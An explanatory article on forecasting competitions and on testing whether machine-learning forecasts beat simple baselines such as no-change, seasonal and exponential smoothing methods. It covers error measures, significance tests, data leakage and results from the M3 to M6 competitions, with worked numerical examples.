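# When learned models beat simple baselines: evidence from forecasting competitions

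## Forecasts, simple baselines and learned models

In a forecasting competition, many entrants predict the same unseen data and the organisers score every entry in the same way. The organisers usually add a few simple rules, such as predicting that next month will equal this month. These rules are called baselines, and a new method's extra complexity is justified only if it beats them. Many entrants now use machine-learning models, and developers often claim that these models forecast better than older, simpler methods. Competition results are a good way to check that claim because the entrants did not choose the data, the baselines or the scoring.

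### What a forecast is and how to test one

A time series is a list of values in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's daily sales of one product or a country's quarterly output. A forecast uses the values up to some date to estimate later ones, and its horizon is how far ahead it reaches. In M5, a 2020 competition on sales at the retailer Walmart, the horizon was 28 days. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that they chose it to suit the decisions that companies make with daily sales forecasts. A method can be more accurate than another at one horizon and less accurate at a different one, so a claim about accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the horizon.

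A point forecast is a single number for each future date. A probability forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes. It can be an interval that should contain the actual value 95% of the time, or a probability for each of several categories. A shop manager who knows only that sales will average ten units a day cannot tell how much spare stock to keep, because that depends on how often sales reach fifteen or twenty. M5 therefore had a second track, in which entrants gave the median and four intervals, from 50% to 99%, for every series.

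Any forecast needs an out-of-sample test, which compares it with data that played no part in building the model. A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a flexible model can memorise the data. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from image recognition, where neural networks can fit very large collections of images almost perfectly even when researchers have assigned the labels at random. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so this fit is no evidence of how the networks would do on new images.

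The M5 organisers split the sales records by date. Entrants first received 1,913 days of data. For practice, they could submit forecasts of the following 28 days up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the data for those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the next 28, with no scores until the contest closed. Practice scores can mislead because a team that submits often enough can end up tuning its model to the practice period. Makridakis and colleagues suspect this is why many M5 teams did not choose their own best forecasts as their final entry.

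A method can also win on one test period by luck. M3, M4 and M5 each had a single test period, and the organisers held back data that already existed. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on stock and fund returns with twelve successive four-week test periods. Teams submitted before each period began, so nobody could look up the results.

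### The baselines

The cheapest baseline in common use is the no-change forecast, which forecasters also call the naive or random-walk forecast. Write y(T) for the latest value and F(T+h) for the forecast h periods ahead. Then

F(T+h) = y(T)

for every h, which is a flat line from the last observation. It is the best possible forecast when the series is a random walk, that is, when each change is independent of everything that came before. It does well in practice too. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods for forecasting demand, cites a study of several businesses by Morlidge (2014) in which half of the companies' forecasts did no better than no change.

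The no-change forecast does badly when a series has a strong seasonal pattern, because December's toy sales are a poor guide to January's. The seasonal no-change forecast takes the value from the same season of the previous cycle:

F(T+h) = y(T+h−m)

where m is the number of periods in a cycle, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern or 7 for daily data with a weekly one. If the horizon is longer than a cycle, the forecaster simply repeats the last full cycle. Some series have two patterns at once. Supermarket sales, for instance, rise on Fridays and also in summer, and the textbook chapter's advice is to follow whichever pattern is stronger, or to average the two forecasts. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baseline* page lists both no-change rules among the baselines on a live leaderboard for large pretrained models, and describes the seasonal rule as famously hard to beat on strongly periodic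 series such as electricity load.

Another variant, the drift method, suits series that grow steadily. Teaching slides from the University of New Mexico define its forecast as the last value plus the average past change for each period ahead, which extends a straight line through the first and last observations.

At the opposite end from no change is the historical mean, the average of all past values. It is the best forecast when a series varies at random around a fixed level. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes the mean and the random walk as two extremes: one gives every past value equal weight, the other puts all the weight on the most recent. Most real series fall somewhere between, and exponential smoothing is the standard way to cover that ground. Its simplest form is

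F(t+1) = α·y(t) + (1−α)·F(t)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The new forecast moves part of the way from the old forecast towards the value that actually occurred. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives a small example with α = 0.3. The forecast was 128 and the actual value was 133, an error of 5, so the next forecast rises by 0.3 × 5 to 129.5.

Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly turns the forecast into a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor. With α = 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. With α = 1, the method reduces to the no-change forecast. Statisticians developed exponential smoothing in the 1950s and 1960s. The fuller versions track a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing parameter. Many competitions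 use one of these versions as their toughest baseline.

ARIMA is the other classical family. The letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average. In a typical ARIMA model the forecaster works with the changes in the series, not its level, and predicts the next change from recent changes and recent forecast errors. With one term of each kind, the forecast is

F(T+1) = y(T) + φ·(y(T) − y(T−1)) + θ·e(T)

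where e(T) = y(T) − F(T) is the latest forecast error, and a computer estimates φ and θ from the past of the series. Suppose the last two values were 129 and 133, the forecast for the latest one was 128, φ is 0.5 and θ is −0.2. The next forecast is then 133 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 134.

The simpler baselines are special cases of this formula. When φ and θ are both zero, the formula gives y(T), the no-change forecast. When φ is zero and θ is −(1−α), it reduces to simple exponential smoothing, which is why the manual for the statistics package Stata can describe that method as optimal for one particular ARIMA process, ARIMA(0,1,1). ARIMA covers more patterns than these baselines, but it has more numbers to estimate, and on a short series those estimates can be poor enough to cancel the gain.

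Averaging several forecasts is also a baseline, and often a very good one. Suppose one method forecasts 90, another forecasts 120, and the actual value is 100. Their errors are −10 and +20, but the average forecast of 105 misses by only 5 because errors with opposite signs partly cancel. When all the methods miss in the same direction, nothing cancels, but the squared error of the average still never exceeds the average of the squared errors. In practice, equal weights often do better than weights that favor the methods with better records, a surprising result that forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation, which *Low-hanging fruit* takes from Claeskens and colleagues (2016), is that the weights are estimates, and errors in estimating them carry into the forecast.

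### Learned models

A learned model is a machine-learning model that takes its form mostly from data. Two kinds dominate the competitions.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be millions, in small steps to reduce the error on past data.

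A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the day a Saturday, did the price fall this week) and predicts one number for all the cases that reach the same end point. A single tree is crude, so gradient boosting builds a long sequence of small trees, fitting each new one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions to make the forecast. To forecast sales, a modeller would typically treat every past day of every product as a separate case, with recent sales, the price, the weekday and any holidays as inputs. Trees are weak at forecasting trends because their predictions cannot go far beyond the range of values in the training data. Modellers also combine trees with neural networks. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) presents one such combination for the M5 data.

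Learned models differ from classical methods mostly in how much the modeller assumes in advance. Exponential smoothing assumes that a series consists of a level, perhaps a trend and perhaps a season, so only a few parameters have to be estimated from the data. If those assumptions are roughly right, a short history is enough. A neural network makes almost no such assumptions and can represent patterns that nobody thought to specify, but it needs far more data to find them. Yearly series in the M3 competition had at least 14 observations, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. Fourteen observations can be enough to estimate one or two smoothing parameters, but not a million weights.

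Januschowski and colleagues argue that the usual split between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods is tribal. They observe that in much of the forecasting literature, "statistical" has in effect meant exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" has meant everything else. Complexity does not separate the two groups cleanly, since exponential smoothing with a damped trend is non-linear and some machine-learning methods are entirely linear. Popular ARIMA software also does a modest kind of learning from data, because it fits many candidate models and keeps the best. The winner of M4 combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, so it belongs to both groups.

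Simple baselines and learned models differ less in computing time than one might expect. Januschowski and colleagues report that, on a large set of weekly retail series, automatic exponential smoothing took about 30 milliseconds per series, while a neural network took about an hour to train on an ordinary laptop and then about 100 milliseconds per series. The larger expense of a learned model tends to be the experimentation beforehand and the skilled people who carry it out.

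The distinction is still useful as a matter of degree. Anyone judging a claim made for a learned model will want to know how many parameters the modeller estimated and from how much data.

### Cross-learning

To make up for the shortage of data in a single series, forecasters can fit one model to many series at once, which they call cross-learning or global modelling. The older practice of fitting a separate model to each series is called local modelling. A local exponential smoothing model of one soap brand's sales uses only that brand's history. A global model uses the histories of thousands of products, so if soap, shampoo and toothpaste all sell better at weekends, all three contribute to a single estimate of the weekend effect. Cross-learning concerns only how the modeller estimates the parameters, and the finished model can still forecast each product from that product's past alone.

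*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that, for any set of series, a global method, which fits one model to all of them, can produce the same forecasts as a collection of local ones, even if the series are not similar. The paper also shows that the total complexity of local modelling grows with every series, whereas a global model stays the same size. M5 had 30,490 series at its most detailed level, one for each product in each store, so a local method with just three parameters per series would have needed 91,470 in total, more than a global model with 50,000. The proof establishes that a suitable global model exists, not that a particular training run will find it, so whether cross-learning helps on a given data set remains an empirical question.

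Januschowski and colleagues, all at Amazon when they wrote, say that in their experience flexible models do well when trained globally on many series, as in routine demand forecasting. They consider the classical approach very efficient when there are only a few series and a researcher can specify a sensible model for each. They base this on practice, not a controlled test, and one of them, David Salinas, helped develop the neural network they use as their example. The competitions allow a more independent check.

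### The M competitions

The M competitions, the best-known series of forecasting competitions, are named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia in Cyprus, who launched the series in 1982. His teams have run all six editions, with support from a forecasting group at the National Technical University of Athens in the recent ones. The early editions drew mainly forecasting specialists, while M5 ran on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes, and attracted thousands of them.

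Earlier studies compared methods that the researchers applied themselves. In the M competitions, people submit their own forecasts, so experts can apply the methods they know best. In M3 and M4 the organisers also concealed what the series were, and in M4 they withheld the starting dates, to prevent anyone from recognising a series and looking up its later values.

| Competition | Date | Data | Methods or teams |
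|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | Results published in 2000 | 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography; mostly monthly, quarterly or yearly | 24 methods |
| M4 | January to May 2018 | 100,000 series from many fields | 61 methods |
| M5 | March to June 2020 | 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart | 5,507 teams in the point-forecast track |
| M6 | February 2022 to February 2023 | Returns on 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, over 12 rounds | 226 teams |

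The last column mixes different kinds of count. The 61 methods in M4 are 49 valid submissions plus 12 that the organisers supplied, according to the *M4 methods* repository. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports 248 entrants, of whom 50 submitted complete forecasts. The M5 count includes teams that submitted only once. The number of series in M5 also overstates how much independent evidence there is, because 12,350 of the 42,840 are totals of the others, such as all food sales in Texas.

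## How to test a claim that a model beats a baseline

A claim that a model forecasts better than a simple rule depends on a comparison of their errors. Testing it involves checking four things in order: the baseline, the score, whether the gap could be due to chance, and leakage, which is information from the test period that reaches the model before it forecasts.

Most of the arithmetic here uses one example. A firm's quarterly sales were 100, 120, 90 and 110 in one year and 104, 125, 93 and 115 in the next. At the end of the second year, a forecaster predicts the third year's sales, which turn out to be 108, 129, 97 and 118. A developer's model is off by 5 units on average over those four quarters.

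### Choosing the baseline

| Quarter of year three | Actual sales | No-change forecast | Seasonal no-change forecast | Seasonal forecast plus average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 115 | 104 | 108.25 |
| 2 | 129 | 115 | 125 | 129.25 |
| 3 | 97 | 115 | 93 | 97.25 |
| 4 | 118 | 115 | 115 | 119.25 |
| Average miss | | 10.5 | 3.75 | 0.5 |

The model's error of 5 is 52% smaller than the no-change forecast's and 33% larger than the seasonal one's. The last column adds 4.25 to the seasonal forecast because sales in the second year were 4, 5, 3 and 5 units above the same quarters of the first. That rule needs no software, and its error is half a unit. Real sales are never this regular, but a developer who reports only the 52% leaves out the comparisons that show the model isn't worth buying.

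The baseline should therefore be the best simple forecast that uses the information the model had. Here the model had two full years of data, enough to show a seasonal pattern, so the baseline may use that pattern too. If a model also receives prices or economic indicators, a plain linear regression on the same inputs is a fair additional baseline. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026), a study of US inflation forecasts, included one for this reason. For oil prices, forecasters must also decide whether a "no change" baseline uses the latest monthly average or the latest daily price.

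The model and the baseline must also use data up to the same date. Suppose the model receives each quarter's sales before it forecasts the next. The no-change forecast must then update too, to 115, 108, 129 and 97, and its average miss becomes 20.25. Updating usually helps a no-change forecast, but it hurts here because sales swing with the season. The model's error of 5 is now 75% smaller than the no-change forecast's, but the seasonal forecast, which gains nothing from the updates, is still more accurate than the model.

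Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report that they regularly find misleading benchmarks in papers at leading machine-learning venues, including some that won best-paper awards. For example, some papers use seasonal data but compare their models only with non-seasonal methods. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a guide to forecasts for small farmers, recommends comparison with leading open-source models as well as with climatology (the historical average for the place and time of year) or persistence (the no-change forecast), because a startup might predict short-term rainfall 30% better than climatology and still do worse than a model that anyone can download.

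Leaving out the baseline can reverse a conclusion. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index with five linear regressions and with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. They tested on 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. The no-change forecast, which predicts that the next close will equal the latest one, had a root mean squared error of 53.16 index points, lower than the best network's 53.97 and the best regression's 54.63. A paper that compared only the networks and regressions would have reported a modest win for neural networks.

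### Choosing the score

Write e(t) = y(t) − F(t) for the forecast error at time t and n for the number of forecasts. The two basic measures are

mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) · Σ |e(t)|

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[(1/n) · Σ e(t)²]

The no-change forecast in the example has errors of −7, 14, −18 and 3. Its MAE is 10.5 and its RMSE is 12.0, which is higher because squaring gives the error of −18 extra weight.

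Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank the same forecasts differently, because predicting the median minimises MAE and predicting the mean minimises RMSE. Consider a product that sells nothing on three days out of five and five units on each of the other two. Forecasting zero every day gives an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 3.16. Forecasting the average, two units, gives a worse MAE of 2.4 but a better RMSE of 2.45. A shop that chose its forecast by MAE and ordered to match would never stock the product. Training can also make a comparison unfair. Hewamalage and colleagues mention papers in which every method is scored on MAE but only the proposed method is trained to minimise it.

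Both measures are in the units of the series, so a series in the millions swamps one in the tens when a competition averages over many series. One remedy is the mean absolute percentage error, the average of 100·|e(t)|/y(t), which explodes when actual values are close to zero. M3 used a variant, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE):

sMAPE = (1/n) · Σ 200·|e(t)| / (|y(t)| + |F(t)|)

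Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is not fully symmetric. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%, so the measure favors forecasts that run slightly high.

A small percentage error is weak evidence that a model beats a baseline. The no-change forecast of the S&P 500 was off by 0.82% on average, and its correlation with the actual index was 0.9973. Any forecast that stays close to yesterday's value will produce similar figures. Plots are weak evidence too, because a no-change forecast that updates daily is the actual series shifted one day to the right, and the two lines nearly coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the error is the vertical distance.

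The relative error avoids these problems by dividing the model's error by the baseline's on the same data. The model beats the baseline only when this ratio is below 1. In the example, it is 5/10.5 = 0.48 against the no-change forecast and 5/3.75 = 1.33 against the seasonal forecast. Dividing the model's average error by the baseline's average error is safer than averaging the quarterly ratios, because a baseline that is exactly right in one quarter makes that quarter's denominator zero.

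Hyndman and Koehler raised that objection in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the model's MAE by the average miss of a one-step no-change forecast over the training data:

MASE = MAE of the model ÷ [1/(T−1) · Σ |y(t) − y(t−1)|]

where T is the number of training observations and the sum runs from t = 2 to T. The first eight quarters differ from their predecessors by 20, 30, 20, 6, 21, 32 and 22, which average 21.6. The model's MASE is 5/21.6 = 0.23.

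MASE divides a model's error by the no-change forecast's average one-step-ahead error in the training period, so a MASE below 1 does not show that the model beat the no-change forecast in the test period, though it is often read that way. The no-change forecast itself has a MASE of 10.5/21.6 = 0.49 in the test year. The score also depends on which rule is used for the denominator. With the seasonal no-change forecast, the training-period average is 4.25 and the same model's MASE is 1.18. Dividing the model's MASE by the baseline's MASE avoids these problems because the denominators cancel, leaving the relative error, which is 1.33 against the seasonal forecast. M5 used the squared version, the root mean squared scaled error, which is the square root of the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean squared one-step change in the training data.

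For probability forecasts of events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and sees only the first happen, scores (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3 = 0.14. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some authors also add the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score.

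A Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the events are, so it needs a baseline as much as any other error does. The Brier skill score provides one:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the model ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A positive skill score means that the model did better than the baseline. A common baseline is the base rate, the share of similar past events that happened. If events of some kind happen 10% of the time, forecasting 10% every time gives a Brier score of 0.09. A model that scores 0.10 on those events does much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but its skill score against the base rate is −0.11. The base rate should come from data before the test period, because a base rate computed from the test outcomes uses information that no forecaster had.

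Economists use the same formula with mean squared errors and call the result the out-of-sample R². Squaring makes improvements look larger. In Agyekum and Obese's study, one model's twelve-month forecasts had an RMSE 39% below that of the no-change forecast, which is equivalent to an out-of-sample R² of 63%.

### Whether the gap could be chance

A test on four quarters provides very little evidence, all of it from one year. A single forecast date gives only one forecast at each horizon for each series. Researchers can get more evidence by moving the date forward step by step, as M6 did over its twelve rounds, forecasting again each time and averaging the results over all the test windows. The training data can either grow with each step or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest values. Growing windows suit short series, and fixed ones help when old data no longer resemble the present.

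Repeated test windows can overlap, which makes their results less independent. Agyekum and Obese had 204 forecasts of inflation twelve months ahead, but forecasts made a month apart cover eleven of the same months, so only about 17 of the 204 do not overlap. A single episode can also dominate the results. When US inflation surged in 2021, the errors of all the models that Agyekum and Obese tracked over time jumped together.

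The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, is the standard way to judge the difference in accuracy between two forecasts. The sales example shows how it works, with the no-change and seasonal forecasts both updated each quarter.

1. Score each forecast at each date, here by absolute error, and subtract. The no-change errors are 7, 21, 32 and 21, and the seasonal errors are 4, 4, 4 and 3. The differences are 3, 17, 28 and 18.
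2. Average the differences, which gives 16.5 in favor of the seasonal forecast.
3. Estimate how far that average could stray by luck. The variance of the four differences is 79.25. Dividing by the number of dates gives 19.8, and the square root, 4.45, is the standard error.
4. Divide the average by its standard error, 16.5/4.45 = 3.7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the statistic would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time in a long test.

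Four quarters is a short test, so a statistic of 3.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers usually apply a correction for short samples, which reduces the statistic to 3.2 here, and compare the result with a Student's t distribution, which allows for more extreme values. With four observations, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.18, so even a forecast that was five times as accurate barely passes.

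Step 3 is harder for horizons longer than one period. The forecasts overlap, so a model that does unusually well in one month will probably do well in the next, and there are fewer independent observations than dates. The test therefore uses the long-run variance, γ(0) + 2·[γ(1) + γ(2) + …], where γ(k) is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.4 and more distant ones have none, the variance rises by a factor of 1.8 and the test statistic falls by a quarter. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that positive correlation is typical in macroeconomic studies, so a test that ignores it will too often conclude that a model beats the baseline.

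The test also assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the period and that differences far apart in time are nearly unrelated. Even when this holds, the 1.96 threshold can be unreliable in short samples, according to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024). The variance estimate can also be negative, which leaves no square root to take. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently for multi-step forecasts in samples of realistic size. When two sets of forecasts are almost identical, the estimate can be close to zero, which can make the statistic extremely large. One of Agyekum and Obese's comparisons produced a statistic of 394,333, which they rightly discard.

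A result that is not significant does not show that two forecasts are equally good. Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten training runs of each of their two best networks and tested the averages against a no-change forecast. Both averages were slightly worse than no change, with p-values of 0.178 and 0.250. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two forecasts were equally accurate. Sitaula and Opitz conclude that 966 days were too few to establish any difference.

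Testing many models raises the chance that one appears to beat the baseline by luck. Suppose a team tries 40 models that are each exactly as accurate as the baseline. Each has a one in 40 chance of passing a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so the team should expect one false winner. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is 64%. By the same arithmetic, about 138 of the 5,507 teams in M5 would have passed if every team had only matched the baseline's accuracy.

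The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 models, the level falls to 0.0625% and the statistic has to exceed about 3.2 instead of 1.96. The correction is strict when the models resemble one another. Hewamalage and colleagues describe alternatives that compare many methods by their average rank across series, and suggest Hochberg's procedure or a similar one when every method is compared with the same baseline. With any correction, the count has to include every model the team tried, and readers seldom learn that number from a paper that reports only the best model.

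### Leakage

A model can beat a good baseline by a statistically convincing margin and still fail in use because it relied on information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that this leakage is easier to cause and harder to detect in forecasting than in most machine learning. As the forecast date moves forward, earlier test data legitimately become training data, and an outsider can rarely check that the software keeps the two separate at each step.

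Future information most often enters through the inputs, usually when someone prepares the data before splitting them. Suppose an analyst smooths the sales series by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbors. The last training value, 115, becomes the average of 93, 115 and 108, and 108 is the first value the model is supposed to predict. Scaling a series by its overall mean, or separating trend from season over its whole length, causes the same problem. Cross-learning can also leak future information. If one series in the training set runs through 2020 and another's test period begins that year, a model fitted to both has already been trained on data from the pandemic. A simpler mistake is to ignore the hour at which data arrive. A model that needs a full day's totals cannot run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five receive its "one-day-ahead" forecast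 on the day it is meant to predict. A model that its developers trained in advance on public data may have been trained on the test series itself, and a language model's training text may include the outcome of a past event it is asked to forecast.

Tuning on the test set is harder to spot, because it can happen even if no version of the model was trained on the test data. The developer tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best on that data. As an example, the weather guidance describes a group that trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good predictions of extreme rain for 2021 to 2025, which it calls a held-out test set. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, and they are much worse in use. The guidance asks developers to disclose any model selection or fine-tuning that used test data. It is safer to choose among versions on a separate validation period before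 the test period, as Sitaula and Opitz did, and to use the test data only once.

Random variation in training creates the same opportunity. A neural network starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design give different errors. Sitaula and Opitz trained each of 24 network designs 30 times and reported the average. They estimate that reporting the best run instead would have lowered the error by 1 to 3 index points. They also estimate that smoothing the test data, which means scoring a model against a cleaned-up price series instead of the prices traders faced, lowers the error by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecasts. With both practices, a model whose properly measured error is about 55 can be reported with an error of about 34, and if the paper also omits the no-change forecast, a reader cannot tell. These estimates are for one index, but the gap is as large as many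 of the gains that papers on stock prediction report.

### Data revised after the forecast date

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate and then revise it, sometimes for years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the first quarter of 2022 at −1.4%, then −1.5%, then −1.6%. A researcher who uses today's figures to simulate a forecast made in 2022 is using numbers that nobody had at the time. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) treats as an open question how much this affects the apparent gains of large pretrained time-series models.

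Agyekum and Obese measured the effect for US inflation. They built two data sets covering 2000 to 2026 from an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that keeps every published version of each series. One held the figures available when a forecaster would have needed them, and the other held today's revised figures. They used eight models to forecast consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from each data set, re-estimating every model each month on past data only. Besides the no-change forecast, the traditional models included a Phillips curve, a regression that predicts inflation from current inflation and unemployment. The learned models included gradient boosting and a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown separately. They scored both sets of forecasts against the final inflation figures. RMSE in percentage points for six of the models, with real-time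 data first and revised data second, was as follows.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Linear regression on all nine inputs | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks its weights) | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
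| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |

For most models, the differences between real-time and revised data are small, partly because consumer price inflation, both the target and a leading input, hardly changes after its first release. Apart from the discarded statistic, none of the 24 comparisons is significant. Real-time data hurts the plain regression on all nine inputs most, raising its error by 22% at twelve months. That regression relies on payrolls, output and a second inflation index, which the agencies revise heavily. Even that gap has a p-value of 0.32, which shows how little the test can detect with so few separate episodes. Some of the revisions also look too large to be news about the economy. The biggest changes yearly output growth by 15.1 percentage points. The authors link it to a 2023 update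 of the national accounts, so it may largely reflect a change in the units of the series.

Gradient boosting is the only learned model with a large advantage, and it keeps that advantage on real-time data. At three months, though, the no-change forecast is more accurate than all seven other models. At twelve months, gradient boosting's error is 33% lower than the Phillips curve's, but the difference is not statistically significant (Diebold-Mariano test, p = 0.224). The six-month result is closer to significance (p = 0.097), but the no-change forecast was the better baseline at that horizon, and the authors did not test against it.

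The random forest was similarly accurate with revised and real-time data, but it relied on different inputs. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, showed this for the model's three-month forecasts. With revised data, the most important input was the price index for personal consumption, the inflation measure that the Federal Reserve prefers. With real-time data, that input ranked sixth of nine, and the model relied mainly on current consumer price inflation. An analyst with only the revised data would have concluded that the consumption index is the best early guide to inflation, even though its first published values were of little use to the model.

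## Single series with short histories: the M3 and M4 competitions

Entrants in M3 and M4 had almost no data except the past values of each series. They had no prices, weather records or economic indicators, and many of the histories were short, which makes it hard for a model to learn from them. A simple statistical method did best in M3, whose results appeared in 2000. In M4, in 2018, the top two methods combined statistics with machine learning. A year later, a pure neural network had a lower error on the same data than any M4 entry, although its developers had the advantage of working after the results were public.

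### M3 and the Theta method

Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran M3 and reported on it in *The M3-competition* (2000). Of the competition's 3,003 series, 1,428 were monthly, 756 quarterly and 645 yearly, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. The 24 methods included no-change rules, exponential smoothing, ARIMA, commercial software and a neural network.

Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos had the most accurate entry, which they called the Theta method. It works in five steps:

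1. Divide out the seasonal pattern, if there is one.
2. Fit a straight line through the adjusted series.
3. Make a second series by doubling every gap between the data and the line, so that a value 3 units above the line moves to 6 units above it.
4. Extend the straight line into the future, and forecast the second series with simple exponential smoothing, which gives a flat line.
5. Average the two forecasts and put the seasonal pattern back.

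Suppose yearly sales were 100, 106, 108, 118 and 118. The best-fitting line rises by 4.8 a year and reaches 124.4 in year six. Doubling each year's distance from the line gives 99.6, 106.8, 106, 121.2 and 116.4, and exponential smoothing of these values with α = 0.5 gives a forecast of 114.65 for every later year. The Theta forecast is the average of the line and the smoothed forecast, 119.5 for year six and 121.9 for year seven. Because the smoothed forecast is flat, the method in effect projects growth at half its past rate, here 2.4 a year. Apart from the seasonal factors, it estimates three numbers: the line's height, its slope and α.

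The top methods had similar errors. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) lists average sMAPE scores of 13.01% for Theta, 13.19% for the commercial package ForecastPro and 13.52% for the plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Theta's error was therefore about 4% lower than that of the plain average, which is easy to set up.

The neural network entered in M3 did worse than the leading methods and about as well as the average statistical method, according to *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018). The paper also describes a follow-up contest, published in 2011, in which 22 neural networks and related methods competed with 11 statistical methods on a subset of the M3 monthly series. Four of the networks did better than the M3 entry, but none beat Theta, and only one beat exponential smoothing with a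 damped trend.

### Ten learned models on the M3 monthly series

A paper on stock prices prompted the 2018 study, which appeared in *PLOS ONE*. The paper's forecasts looked too accurate to Makridakis and colleagues, since share prices are close to a random walk. They asked its authors for the details needed to replicate it but got no answer, even after the journal's editor suggested a second author to contact. They also criticized the wider literature on machine-learning forecasts because researchers tested their methods on only one or a handful of series, often forecast just one step ahead, and left out simple benchmarks.

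To address these complaints, Makridakis and colleagues took 1,045 monthly series from M3, each between 81 and 126 months long, and held back the last 18 months of each. They compared eight statistical methods with ten learned ones, including several kinds of neural network, a regression tree and a nearest-neighbor method. One of the statistical methods was Naïve2, which divides out the seasonal pattern, forecasts no change and puts the pattern back. They fitted every learned model separately to each series.

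For forecasts one month ahead, the six most accurate methods were all statistical. Automatic ARIMA had an sMAPE of 7.19%. The multilayer perceptron, a standard small neural network and one of the two best learned models, had 8.39%, only 0.19 points better than Naïve2. Naïve2 beat half of the learned models. The statistical methods also generally stayed ahead at horizons of up to 18 months, whichever of three approaches the researchers used to extend the networks' forecasts.

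The comparison was not perfectly fair to either side. The researchers chose how to prepare the data for the learned models by trying several options on the perceptron and keeping the one that forecast the 18 test months best. This leakage should have helped the learned models, which still lost. On the other hand, the researchers picked several of the statistical methods because these had done well in M3, on data that included the same series. Assimakopoulos, a co-author, also co-invented Theta. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a gap of 1.2 points. The researchers limit the finding to data like M3's and say that learned models might do better on much longer series.

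### Why short, noisy series favor few parameters

The small network lost even though it fitted the past better. Its error on the training months was 2.11%, against 2.59% for ARIMA, and some of the models with the closest fit were among the worst forecasters. A standard result for linear regression shows how this can happen. If a model has p parameters and n observations, the noise in the series has variance σ², and the model is flexible enough to contain the true pattern, then

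expected squared error on the training data = σ²·(1 − p/n)

expected squared error on new data of the same kind = σ²·(1 + p/n)

Each extra parameter lets a model fit past data more closely, but part of what it fits is noise that will not recur, which makes forecasts worse. Adding a parameter improves forecasts only if it also captures a real pattern.

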